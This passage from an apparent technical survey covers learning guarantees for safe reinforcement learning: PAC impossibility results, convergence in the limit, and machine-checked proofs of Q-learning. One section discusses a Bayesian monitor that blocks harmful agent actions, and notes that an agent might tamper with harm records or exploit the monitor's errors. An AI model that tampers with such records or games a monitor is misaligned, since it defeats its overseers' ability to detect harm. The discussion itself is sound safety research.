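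"Never enter q" has the same problem in the same two MDPs. The proof extends to every other formula that no fixed number of steps can settle. For any such formula, there is a repeating pattern that satisfies it if continued forever but could be broken off at any time in a way that violates it, or one that violates it if continued forever but could be broken off in a way that satisfies it. For example, a car that stays parked forever satisfies "never pass the sign", but it could start moving at any time and pass the sign. Yang and colleagues use the pattern to label the states of two similar MDPs, so that learning the formula would require telling the two MDPs apart. Rajeev Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker result, that at least one safety specification is not PAC-learnable.

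The theorem also covers learners that can sample any state and action in a simulator, but not an engineer who reads the probabilities from the simulator's code, since the environment is then no longer unknown.

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 existing learning algorithms on the example, with ε = 0.1 and values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. They measured how often each algorithm returned a near-optimal policy after 10 to 100,000 samples. For every p, the success rate rose from about 0 to about 1 as samples accumulated, but smaller values of p required more samples. A gridworld gave similar results. The theorem already applies to all algorithms, so the experiments mainly show that the effect appears at ordinary probabilities. In practice p is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a learner has had enough samples.

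### A known minimum transition probability

One way around the theorem is to assume a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. The zero-failure rule, with p_min in place of ε, then gives the number of times the learner must try an action without leaving a set of states before it can conclude, with confidence error δ, that the action never leads out of that set. This number is six for p_min = 1/3 and δ = 0.1, and 6.9 million for p_min = 0.000001 and δ = 0.001.

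Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this rule to estimate the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. Their algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. It simulates runs, choosing actions that look promising, and counts where each action leads.
2. It subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency to get a lower estimate of that transition's probability. The probability left over might lead anywhere, so the algorithm counts it as certain failure for the lower bound on success and certain success for the upper bound.

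Suppose an action is tried five times and leads to the goal once and to a dead end four times. The observed frequency of the dead end is 0.8, and the margin at δ = 0.1 is 0.48. The probability of the dead end is therefore at least 0.32, and the chance of success is at most 0.68. On this example, an earlier algorithm with the same assumption would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

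The algorithm can stop at any time and report an interval, but the interval may be too wide to be useful. Ashok and colleagues gave it 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks. They also tried a version that is given the number of possible next states for each action, so it does not have to rule out unseen exits statistically. The table gives the width of the final interval for five of the benchmarks.

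| Benchmark | States | Width, knowing only p_min | Width, also knowing the number of next states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.009 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.059 | 0.00007 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.867 | 0 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0.026 | 0 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.006 |

With only p_min, a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on six benchmarks but still had an uninformative width of 1 on five others. When the number of next states was also known, all 16 intervals were narrower than 0.1. Knowing which transitions are possible was much more useful than knowing p_min.

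The stated confidence calls for some caution because how often the algorithm tries an action depends on the outcomes of earlier tries. The confidence sequences of Kueffner and colleagues account for this dependence, but the safety margin used here does not.

### Recurrence time

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes a different number, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, a run in a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set at least twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all policies that choose actions by the current state alone. The first T steps of a run are therefore usually enough to infer its long-run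 behavior.

This makes it easy to test a finished controller against an infinite-run objective. An engineer who knows T can simulate runs of length T and record whether each one ends up in a set that satisfies the objective. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, about 38,000 runs are enough to estimate the probability of success to within two percentage points.

To find a good policy, Perez and colleagues adapt R-max:

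1. Treat every state–action pair with fewer than k tries as leading straight to success.
2. Compute the best policy in this optimistic model.
3. Follow that policy for T steps from the starting state, and record the transitions.
4. Repeat until every pair that the policy can reach within T steps has k tries.

They set

k = ln(2SA/δ) × (ST/ε)² / 2

rounded up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of satisfying the objective is then within 6ε of the best. They also bound the number of steps on which the policy is more than 9ε below the best while the algorithm runs. Up to logarithmic factors, it is S³AT³/ε⁴, with confidence 1 − 2δ. The bound is a polynomial, as PAC learning requires, but T has joined S and A as a quantity that the engineer must supply.

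In one test, an agent had to visit two places on a small grid repeatedly without falling into a trap. The problem had 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires k, the number of tries per state–action pair, to be about 71 million, and the program ran for 40 minutes. This guarantees only a success probability within 0.3 of the best. However, Perez and colleagues never saw a run return a suboptimal policy, and they suggest that k may be larger than necessary. In a second test, on a chain of states, a small k was usually enough.

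### Where the extra knowledge could come from

A limit on rare transitions also implies a limit on T, but a very loose one. Perez and colleagues proved that

T ≤ 2S × ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^S)

In the grid example, the rarest transition has a probability of 0.2, so the formula gives an upper bound on T of about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. An engineer who wants to use the recurrence time therefore needs a more direct way to determine it.

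Sometimes these numbers are known from the system's design. Ashok and colleagues note that chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and that for models written in the language of PRISM, a verification tool, one can infer p_min without building the whole state space. Similarly, if a communication protocol picks a random waiting time from eight options, its designers know the smallest probability because they chose it.

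Both p_min and the recurrence time are harder to determine for a car on a road. p_min depends partly on how the engineer divides distance and speed into cells, and a finer grid usually makes this smallest probability smaller. Every approach to a stop sign ends within a minute or so, but the recurrence time is that short only if a parked car can never start to roll. If the brakes slip once in a billion steps, the parked state is not permanent and the true recurrence time is enormous. In Yang and colleagues' example, p = 0.000001 means a recurrence time of about three million steps at ε = 0.05.

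Choosing either number therefore means making a claim about events that nobody has seen. Data can show that a claimed p_min is too high, for instance if a transition occurs far less often than p_min allows, but no amount of data can confirm that no rarer transition exists. An engineer who sets p_min too high gets no warning that the guarantee has failed. The engineer has to base the claim on physics, design documents or records of similar systems. Palasamudram and colleagues regard such parameters as typically unknown. Their algorithm refines its estimates in stages and reaches the best policy only in the limit.

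### Objectives that depend little on the distant future

Changing the objective can also restore PAC learning. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective here is any rule that gives each infinite run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

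The proof cuts off each run after H steps and scores it as if some fixed, arbitrary ending followed. This changes no score by more than ε, so a policy within ε of the best for the shortened objective is within 2ε of the best for the original. The shortened objective has a fixed horizon, and PAC algorithms for that case already exist. If a program can compute the score to any desired precision, it can also compute H, so the whole procedure can run on a computer.

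Discounted reward satisfies the condition because rewards after step H add up to at most γ^H/(1 − γ). The objective "never pass the sign" does not satisfy it because, for any H, a car that first passes the sign after step H scores 0 and a car that never passes it scores 1, even if their first H steps are identical. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the condition holds exactly for the formulas whose truth can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

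An objective is PAC-learnable here if a finite number of samples is enough, even if that number is impractically large. The proof treats every possible history as a separate state. With three states and two actions, there are already 60 million ten-step histories. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that is PAC-learnable without meeting it.

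The theorem applies to three kinds of objective whose PAC-learnability was previously unknown. The first is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks past events and pays discounted rewards accordingly, for example for reaching a goal only after collecting a key. The second is geometric temporal logic, which gives each "always" or "eventually" a random expiry time. The third translates an ordinary temporal-logic formula into discounted rewards. A policy that is optimal for these rewards is also optimal for the formula if the discount factors are close enough to 1. How close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so choosing them raises the original difficulty again.

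### What discounting and cutting off change

Discounting makes "always" learnable because late failures barely change a policy's value. Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for every step behind the line and nothing after it crosses. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never crosses has value 100, and one with a one-in-a-million chance of crossing at each step has value 99.99. A learner with ε = 1 may return either policy, even though the second eventually crosses with probability 1.

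A discount factor closer to 1 makes the difference visible, but learning takes longer. To give late failures significant weight, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) must increase from 100 steps to about a million, the number of steps between failures. With the same ε, this increase multiplies the number of steps in Strehl and colleagues' bound by 10²⁴.

An objective with a fixed time limit is easier to interpret. For example, the careless policy satisfies "does not cross within 1,000 steps" 99.9 percent of the time. Cars also have finite service lives, so an engineer can replace "never" with a limit on the probability of failure per approach. If a car makes a million approaches and the chance of any failure should stay below 1 percent, a limit of 10⁻⁸ per approach is enough.

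Learning is a poor way to reach a limit like that because the number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε². Tightening ε from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ multiplies that number by a trillion. The number of test runs needed under the zero-failure rule grows only with 1/ε, so the same change multiplies it by a million, to about 690 million at δ = 0.001. Learning a policy with a modest ε, or with no guarantee, and then testing the frozen policy therefore takes far fewer runs.

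## Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Yang and colleagues proved that no fixed number of samples guarantees a near-optimal policy for "never pass the sign" in an unknown environment. A learner that runs forever can still converge to an optimal policy. Convergence with probability 1 means that in every infinite learning history, except for a set with total probability zero, the policy's shortfall eventually stays below 1 percent, later stays below 0.1 percent, and so on. The time this takes varies between histories, and the convergence guarantee sets no limit on it.

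### Why Q-learning converges

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. When action a in state s yields reward r and leads to state s′, the learner changes that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). This target is unreliable because the table entries for s′ are estimates and s′ is only one of the states that might have followed.

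Contraction reduces the errors in the estimates. If the learner could average over all possible next states and update the whole table at once, an update would reduce a largest error of 100 to at most 100γ. Neither averaging nor taking a maximum can increase the largest error, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. For γ = 0.99, about 460 such updates reduce an error of 100 to less than 1.

The random next state introduces sampling errors, which average zero and cancel out in the long run if the step sizes α meet two conditions. For each state and action, the sum of α over all visits must be infinite, and the sum of α² must be finite. Setting α = 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both. If the steps shrink too fast, the estimate can stop short of the correct value. With steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, 58 percent of the starting error would remain even if the target were exactly right every time.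 With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate never settles, because the last few outcomes always move it noticeably.

An infinite sum over visits requires infinitely many visits, so the learner has to keep trying every action in every state. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability and otherwise the action with the highest entry. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives the full argument using only one outside result, from the theory of noisy iterative methods.

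*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives from this theorem that the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest entry in the table, is optimal in the limit. The guarantee does not cover the learner's own behaviour while it fills in the table, which may never become optimal. For example, a car that explores by picking a random action on 1 percent of steps will do so forever, including just before stop signs.

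### Learning without a discount factor

The objective "reach the goal eventually" has no discount factor, which is equivalent to setting γ = 1, so the update is no longer a contraction. Suppose a parked car can stay parked, and the table wrongly gives that action a 90 percent chance of eventually reaching the goal. Staying parked keeps the car in the same state, so the update compares the 90 percent estimate with itself and leaves it unchanged.

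Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, recover a contraction for MDPs in which every run eventually ends, whatever the learner does. They divide the error in each state by the longest expected time to the end from that state over all policies. If T is the largest of these times, an exact update multiplies the largest scaled error by at most 1 − 1/T, which is 0.99 when T = 100. This factor acts like a discount factor, and the learner does not need to know T.

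If the system can stay in a region forever without finishing, the engineer must first merge each such region into a single state. Chang and Bansal did this for three of their nine benchmarks. Merging requires knowing which transitions are possible, which a learner in an unknown environment does not know at the start.

The algorithm has two versions, both with a proof of convergence. The forward version updates the table during the run, while the backward version stores the whole run and then updates the table from the last step to the first. In a benchmark where the target is at least 76 steps from the start, the backward version found the correct success probability, 1, within 215 samples. The forward version still had an error of 1 after 280 million samples, although every run had reached the target. Its updates carry a success back only one state per run, and the average at each state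 still includes all the earlier zeros.

The backward version's speed partly reflects the choice of benchmarks. In six of the nine, the best success probability is exactly 1, and the first successful run sets the estimate to 1, as it would even if the true value were 0.5. In a seventh, the true value is 0.00002 and the estimate starts at 0, so it counts as accurate from the first sample. The other two, with true values of 0.55 and 0.5, are a better guide to speed, and they took about 10,000 and 10 million samples respectively.

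### Turning "always" into an average reward

No translation into discounted rewards preserves the best policy for every temporal-logic formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses the long-run average reward per step instead. If the car receives a reward of 1 for each step until it crosses the line, a crossing after a million steps hardly affects the discounted total, but it reduces the long-run average from 1 to 0.

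Some specifications also require memory. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that visits once and a car that never visits can have the same average reward, because one visit does not change the average over an infinite run. No such reward can single out the correct behaviour, but a reward machine can do so by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

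Their general construction does not require knowing which transitions are possible. The machine records every transition seen so far and uses this record to identify regions where the system could apparently stay forever and satisfy the specification. In such a region, it gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the controller follows a fixed pattern of actions for staying there. Whenever the machine records a new transition, it identifies these regions again. Le and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability of satisfying the specification. The drawback is that the machine's size grows exponentially.

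One method finds the policy with the best average reward by solving a series of discounted problems with an ordinary PAC algorithm. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an error level of 1/k and an allowed failure probability of 1/k². As the discount factor approaches 1, late rewards count almost as much as early ones, and from some round on, any policy accurate enough for the discounted problem is exactly optimal for the average reward. The allowed failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is finite and, with probability 1, only finitely many rounds fail.

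### Guessing the smallest transition probability

Palasamudram and colleagues reach the same kind of guarantee without using rewards. Ashok and colleagues' PAC algorithm requires p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The new algorithm guesses this number and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, the guess, the error level ε and the confidence error δ are all 1/2^k, and the algorithm does the following:

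1. It simulates a number of runs and counts where each action leads. It mostly takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but sometimes takes random ones.
2. It looks for regions that the system seems unable to leave, applying the zero-failure rule as Ashok and colleagues did but with its guess in place of p_min. It merges each such region into a single state.
3. It computes lower and upper bounds on the best success probability, with the same kind of safety margin that Ashok and colleagues used.
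4. It outputs the policy that looks best according to the upper bounds, then starts stage k + 1.

Suppose the rarest transition has a probability of 0.001. In stage 5 the guess is 1/32, which is far too high, so the algorithm may treat a region with a rare exit as closed. In stage 10 the guess is 1/1,024, just below the true value. From then on, given enough runs, each stage k has a PAC guarantee that its policy is within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

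The algorithm considers only policies that assign one fixed action to each state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, any such policy whose success probability is within 1/2^k of the best is optimal.

The proof ends with the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which states that if the probabilities of a series of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. In the example, δ halves at each stage, so the chances of failure from stage 10 on are at most 1/1,024, 1/2,048 and so on, which add up to at most 1/512. There is therefore almost surely a last stage with a suboptimal policy. If δ were fixed at 1 percent, these bounds would have an infinite sum, and the algorithm could go on producing a bad policy in one stage out of every hundred.

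Le and colleagues' theorem on average rewards, like the result of Palasamudram and colleagues, gives exactly optimal policies from some round on. Palasamudram and colleagues describe their result as stronger because they read Le and colleagues as proving only that the value converges. The staged proof's main advance is that it relates the round at which this begins to two properties of the environment, p_min and the gap between policies.

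### Why the learner cannot tell that it has finished

The learner knows neither of those properties. Palasamudram and colleagues derived a lower bound on the gap, but it is very small. For seven states, two actions and transitions decided by a coin flip, the bound is 1/2^70, so it guarantees optimal policies only from about stage 70.

A cleverer stopping rule would not help in general, as a variation on Yang and colleagues' example shows. In this variation, the learner has to find out which of two actions leads to the good state, and each try has only a tiny probability p of revealing it. Suppose some rule always stopped the learner eventually and was right with high confidence in every environment. It would also have to stop, say within N tries, in an environment where neither action has any effect. In an environment where one action does lead to the good state but p is much smaller than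 1/N, the learner almost certainly sees no effect in N tries either, so it stops at the same point and has to guess which action is right.

Palasamudram and colleagues ran nine benchmarks ten times each, and the algorithm found good policies long before it could verify that they were good. The policy typically settled by stage 2, but in a benchmark about philosophers sharing forks, the gap between the upper and lower bounds began to narrow only around stage 16. In the largest benchmark, the algorithm found an optimal policy after visiting about 4 percent of the 27,766 states. The experimenters could tell these policies were optimal because they had the true models.

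The convergence theorem does not cover the program they ran, because it requires a number of runs that they call "astronomically large". With seven states, two actions and random choices on a tenth of steps, the proof has to allow for a transition that, at stage 10, occurs about once in 10³⁰ runs. The program used far fewer runs, a number that grows with k² and in proportion to the number of states found. The results therefore support the algorithm's design, but not its guarantee.

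Chang and Bansal reran the staged algorithm. After 36 hours, its estimate of the best success probability was reliably within 0.01 of the truth on only two of the nine benchmarks. This is compatible with the earlier, more favorable result because Chang and Bansal measured the midpoint of the algorithm's bounds, not the quality of its policy.

### A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

Limit guarantees can also apply to a monitor that estimates how dangerous a proposed action is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories about the world, one of which is true. Each theory has a prior probability, predicts the observations, and gives a probability that the action will cause harm. After each observation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted it well, and the updated probabilities are called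 the posterior. The monitor blocks an action if a plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

For i.i.d. data, the monitor multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues proved that after some number of observations, the harm probability predicted by the chosen theory is never below the true one. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

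This guarantee is asymptotic, and the monitor can be badly wrong at any finite time. Suppose the road is icy, and braking late has a 50 percent chance of carrying the car past the sign. The monitor still assigns a posterior of only 0.1 to the theory that the road is icy, and 0.9 to a theory that the road is dry and the risk is 10 percent. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its risk gives 0.05 for the icy theory and 0.09 for the dry one, so the monitor picks the dry theory and reports a risk of 10 percent.

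Their bound for data that are not i.i.d. holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality the posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. The monitor ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the monitor keeps the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the true theory is kept, the largest harm probability among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true harm probability.

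If the icy theory had a prior of 0.2 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.01. A posterior of 0.1 is well above that, so the theory stays on the list and the monitor reports 50 percent. But to choose α, the engineer must know a lower limit on the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory is true. As with p_min, the finite-time guarantee depends on a number that the data cannot confirm.

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. The payouts depended on an unknown vector with 1,024 equally likely values, and an agent played up to 25 rounds. With α close to 0, the monitor based on the second bound rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the monitor did about as well as one that averaged the harm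 probability over all theories. The theorem applies only if α is below 1/1,024, which is toward the cautious end of the range.

At high values of α, the monitor also usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 percent chance of an explosion. Across all actions, its estimate was still at or above the true risk more often than the theorem required, but the overestimates came mostly from safer actions. A limit on the risk of each action can also leave a high risk over a whole game. Even a monitor that knew the true probabilities let many agents blow up when it allowed a 10 percent risk per round, since the chance of at least one explosion in 25 such rounds is 93 percent.

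An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. The theory "this variable shows whether harm occurred" and the theory "this variable shows whether someone recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of data collected during that time can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the monitor can block the first attempt.

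Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open. For realistic sets of theories, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior and search for the most pessimistic plausible theory, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. They also give no limit on how often the monitor would block harmless actions.

### Any behaviour at any finite time

Limit theorems hold whatever the learner does in its first n rounds, for any n. This is a practical problem as well as a logical one, since Chang and Bansal's forward version used 280 million samples without success.

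One reply is that a guarantee of convergence rules out methods that stay wrong however much data they receive. For example, a learner trained on discounted rewards translated from temporal logic may settle on the wrong policy if the discount factor is too low, and further training does not correct it.

Another reply is that some convergent algorithms also have known convergence rates. Q-learning with discounted rewards has finite-sample bounds. However, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* notes that these bounds grow faster with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) than the bounds for methods that learn a model. For undiscounted objectives, the rates depend on quantities such as T and p_min, which the engineer usually does not know.

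The most useful reply is to combine the limit theorem with testing. An engineer can freeze the policy after each stage and test it on new runs of fixed length, as with any finished controller. To keep the total chance that a bad policy ever passes to at most δ, the kth test can use a confidence error of δ/2^k, by the same arithmetic as in the staged algorithm. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first test takes 757 runs without a failure, and each later test takes about 69 more than the one before. The assurance about the installed policy then comes entirely from the test. The limit theorem only gives the engineer reason to expect that longer training will help, provided that a good enough policy exists.

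### When exploration is fatal

Q-learning's convergence theorem requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. This is harmless in a simulator that restarts after a crash, but a car wrecked on a real road cannot keep trying actions, so the theorem does not apply. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake reversible.

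*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption. It considers agents that never restart and cannot rule out any environment a computer program could describe. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) had constructed one, which explores more often when it expects to learn more.

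An agent can satisfy this definition even after a disaster, because one stuck in a trap from which nothing can be gained is already doing as well as possible. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true environment offers no way of getting nearly maximal reward forever, agents that satisfy the definition end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer has any recurring opportunity to destroy itself.

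To be asymptotically optimal in every possible environment, an agent must repeat every behaviour infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. Suppose it drove off a certain kind of cliff only a finite number of times. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives maximal reward forever after one more attempt. The agent would behave identically in that environment and miss the reward, so it would not be optimal there. But if each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts shrinks toward zero as n grows.

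The proof depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. If an engineer builds in the knowledge that nothing good lies beyond a cliff, the agent doesn't need to check. A safety filter like that of Oh and colleagues rules out all unsafe actions at once, so the learner only has to try the safe ones. Both solutions require someone to know in advance where the danger is.

Cohen and colleagues propose giving up optimality and instead having the agent learn from a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise takes the action it currently believes is best. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also tested Mentee in a simulated grid with permanent traps, using a mentor that knew where the traps were but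 otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 7 percent of steps and earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can still walk into a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

A guarantee that an agent will match a mentor in the limit also doesn't limit how much reward it loses on the way. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) bounds the agent's regret, the total reward lost compared with a benchmark. The agent can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question approach zero. If an agent fell into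 a costly trap early on, it would keep losing reward at every step, and its regret would grow in proportion to time.

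## Machine-checked proofs of learning guarantees

Convergence proofs are long, and referees miss some of the mistakes in them. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step back to the axioms. Researchers in learning theory also use Coq (now called Rocq) and Isabelle.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is a good task for language models because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

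A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Someone who trusts the checker can skip the proof, but still has to read the theorem, every definition it uses and the list of axioms.

### Errors in published convergence proofs

Zhang lists several published errors in reinforcement learning theory. A major result in a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and an estimate of its value together, was entirely wrong. In 2021, Wan and colleagues pointed out that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had given only a pseudo-proof of what became their main result. The second edition of Vivek Borkar's well-known textbook fixes a major gap in the first. Zhang adds that specialists know of other, undocumented gaps.

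These errors arise partly because the standard method of proof treats the noisy sequence of updates as an approximation to the solution of a differential equation, and many details of that approximation are easy to get wrong.

Another difficulty is that "with probability 1" refers to infinite learning histories. A rigorous proof has to construct a probability distribution over all these histories, then show that every event and average used in the proof is well defined under that distribution. Zhang knows of no earlier paper in the field that did all of this. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, the missing steps can probably be filled in. For infinite MDPs, Zhang thinks there is a good chance that some published theorems need extra assumptions.

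### Value iteration in Coq

The first formal proofs concerned methods that do not learn from samples. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, used Coq to verify value iteration and policy iteration, which find the best policy in a finite MDP whose transition probabilities are known. Value iteration starts with any estimate V₀ of how good each state is and repeatedly computes

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γVₙ(s′)]

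where the sum runs over next states s′, and R is the reward. This is the exact update that Q-learning approximates with single samples. With a discount factor γ below 1, it is a contraction, so the estimates converge to the correct values.

Formal proofs about limits usually require long calculations with small error terms. CertRL avoids most of them with a rule called metric coinduction. To show that the limit of a contraction has some property, it is enough to show that:

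- the property holds for some starting point
- each update preserves it
- the property is closed, meaning that whenever it holds for every member of a convergent sequence, it also holds for the limit

Suppose rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99. If every value is at most 100, then after an update every value is at most 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. "At most 100" is a closed property, so the correct values are also at most 100. The argument fails for "below 100", which is not closed. If a car earns a reward of 1 at every step, value estimates that start at 0 stay below 100 in every round, but their limit is exactly 100.

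Real programs stop after finitely many rounds, so the library also includes a proof that n rounds of value iteration, starting from zero, give the best achievable value over n steps. Many programs instead stop when no value changes by more than a chosen threshold. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, the values could still be wrong by almost 1.

### Dvoretzky's theorem

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities has to work with noisy samples. Aryeh Dvoretzky proved a general theorem about such processes in the 1950s, and Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, verified it in Coq. It concerns a sequence of estimates xₙ of an unknown number x\*:

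xₙ₊₁ = mₙ + wₙ

Here mₙ is the expected next estimate given everything so far, and wₙ is noise. The estimates converge to x\* with probability 1 under two conditions:

- The noise has mean zero given the past, and its variances have a finite sum.
- |mₙ − x\*| ≤ max(aₙ, (1 + bₙ)|xₙ − x\*| − cₙ), where aₙ, bₙ and cₙ are never negative, aₙ shrinks to zero, the bₙ have a finite sum and the cₙ have an infinite sum.

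Under the second condition, an average step brings the estimate closer to x\* by cₙ, apart from a small stretch bₙ, until it is within aₙ of x\*. The cₙ add up to infinity, so the estimate can cover any starting distance. The finite sums prevent the stretching and the noise from undoing this progress forever.

For example, an engineer might estimate a car's average stopping distance by starting with the first measurement and, after n measurements, moving the estimate 1/(n + 1) of the way toward the next one. This gives the ordinary average, and Dvoretzky's theorem implies that it converges to the true mean if the measurements are independent and have finite variance. Vajjha and colleagues chose this theorem because it also implies convergence for Q-learning and for several forms of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.

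The Coq proof covers updates to a single number and had not yet been extended to Q-learning, which updates a whole table. Zhang also points out that Dvoretzky's theorem easily handles only an older version of Q-learning, in which each table entry has its own step size that depends on how often the learner has visited it. Most practitioners use one step size for the whole table and shrink it as the total number of steps grows. Applying the theorem to this version requires a proof that the step sizes at the visits to each entry add up to infinity. This is true under moderate conditions, but hard to formalize.

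### Q-learning in Lean

Zhang proved convergence in Lean by another route, using the single shrinking step size. The theorem says that the Q-learning table converges to the correct values with probability 1, under these assumptions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The learner chooses actions by a fixed policy that does not change during learning.
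- The sequence of state–action pairs is irreducible, meaning that the learner can get from any pair to any other.
- The sequence is aperiodic, meaning that the possible return times to a pair have no common divisor greater than 1.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

The samples are Markovian, meaning they come from one continuing run in which each state depends on the previous one. Zhang also proved a version for independent samples that allows any step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum.

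Some of these conditions exclude ordinary training setups. Irreducibility fails if a simulated car stays wrecked after a crash, though it can hold if the car begins a new approach after each stop or crash. If the simulator restarts after exactly 100 steps and the state includes the step number, every return to a state takes a multiple of 100 steps, so the sequence is periodic. The requirement of a fixed policy also excludes the common practice of favouring the actions that look best so far. Zhang expects a proof for changing policies to require major changes to the framework.

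The lower limit of 2/3 on ν comes from the method of proof and not from Q-learning itself. A proof on paper already covers ν = 1, and Zhang expects it to be straightforward to formalize.

The proof tracks a single measure of the table's error and shows that it is almost a supermartingale, the kind of quantity used earlier in certificates for random systems. If zₙ is this measure, then its expected next value, given the past, is at most

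(1 − Tₙ)zₙ + CTₙ²

where C is a constant and the Tₙ, like the step sizes, have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. By a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund, zₙ then goes to zero with probability 1.

Q-learning shrinks the largest error in the table, but the proof requires a smooth function of the entries, and the largest error isn't one. Zhang therefore uses the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the errors, which is close to the largest error when p is large. For the stop-sign car with 6,000 state–action pairs, all visited equally often, and γ = 0.99, p would have to exceed about five million, but a limit theorem only requires that such a p exist.

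Markovian samples are also a problem because the next sample depends on the current state, which makes it biased. Zhang handles this by grouping the steps into blocks. Within a long enough block, the effect of the starting state mostly fades, so the samples represent the long-run mix of states and the remaining bias is small enough for the proof.

A similar theorem covers linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good each state is under a fixed policy, using a weighted sum of known features such as distance and speed. The theorem requires an irreducible and aperiodic sequence of states, the same step sizes, and linearly independent features. The weights then converge with probability 1 to the point where the average update is zero. The estimates may still be wrong, because a weighted sum of the features may be unable to represent the true values.

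### Finite-sample bounds

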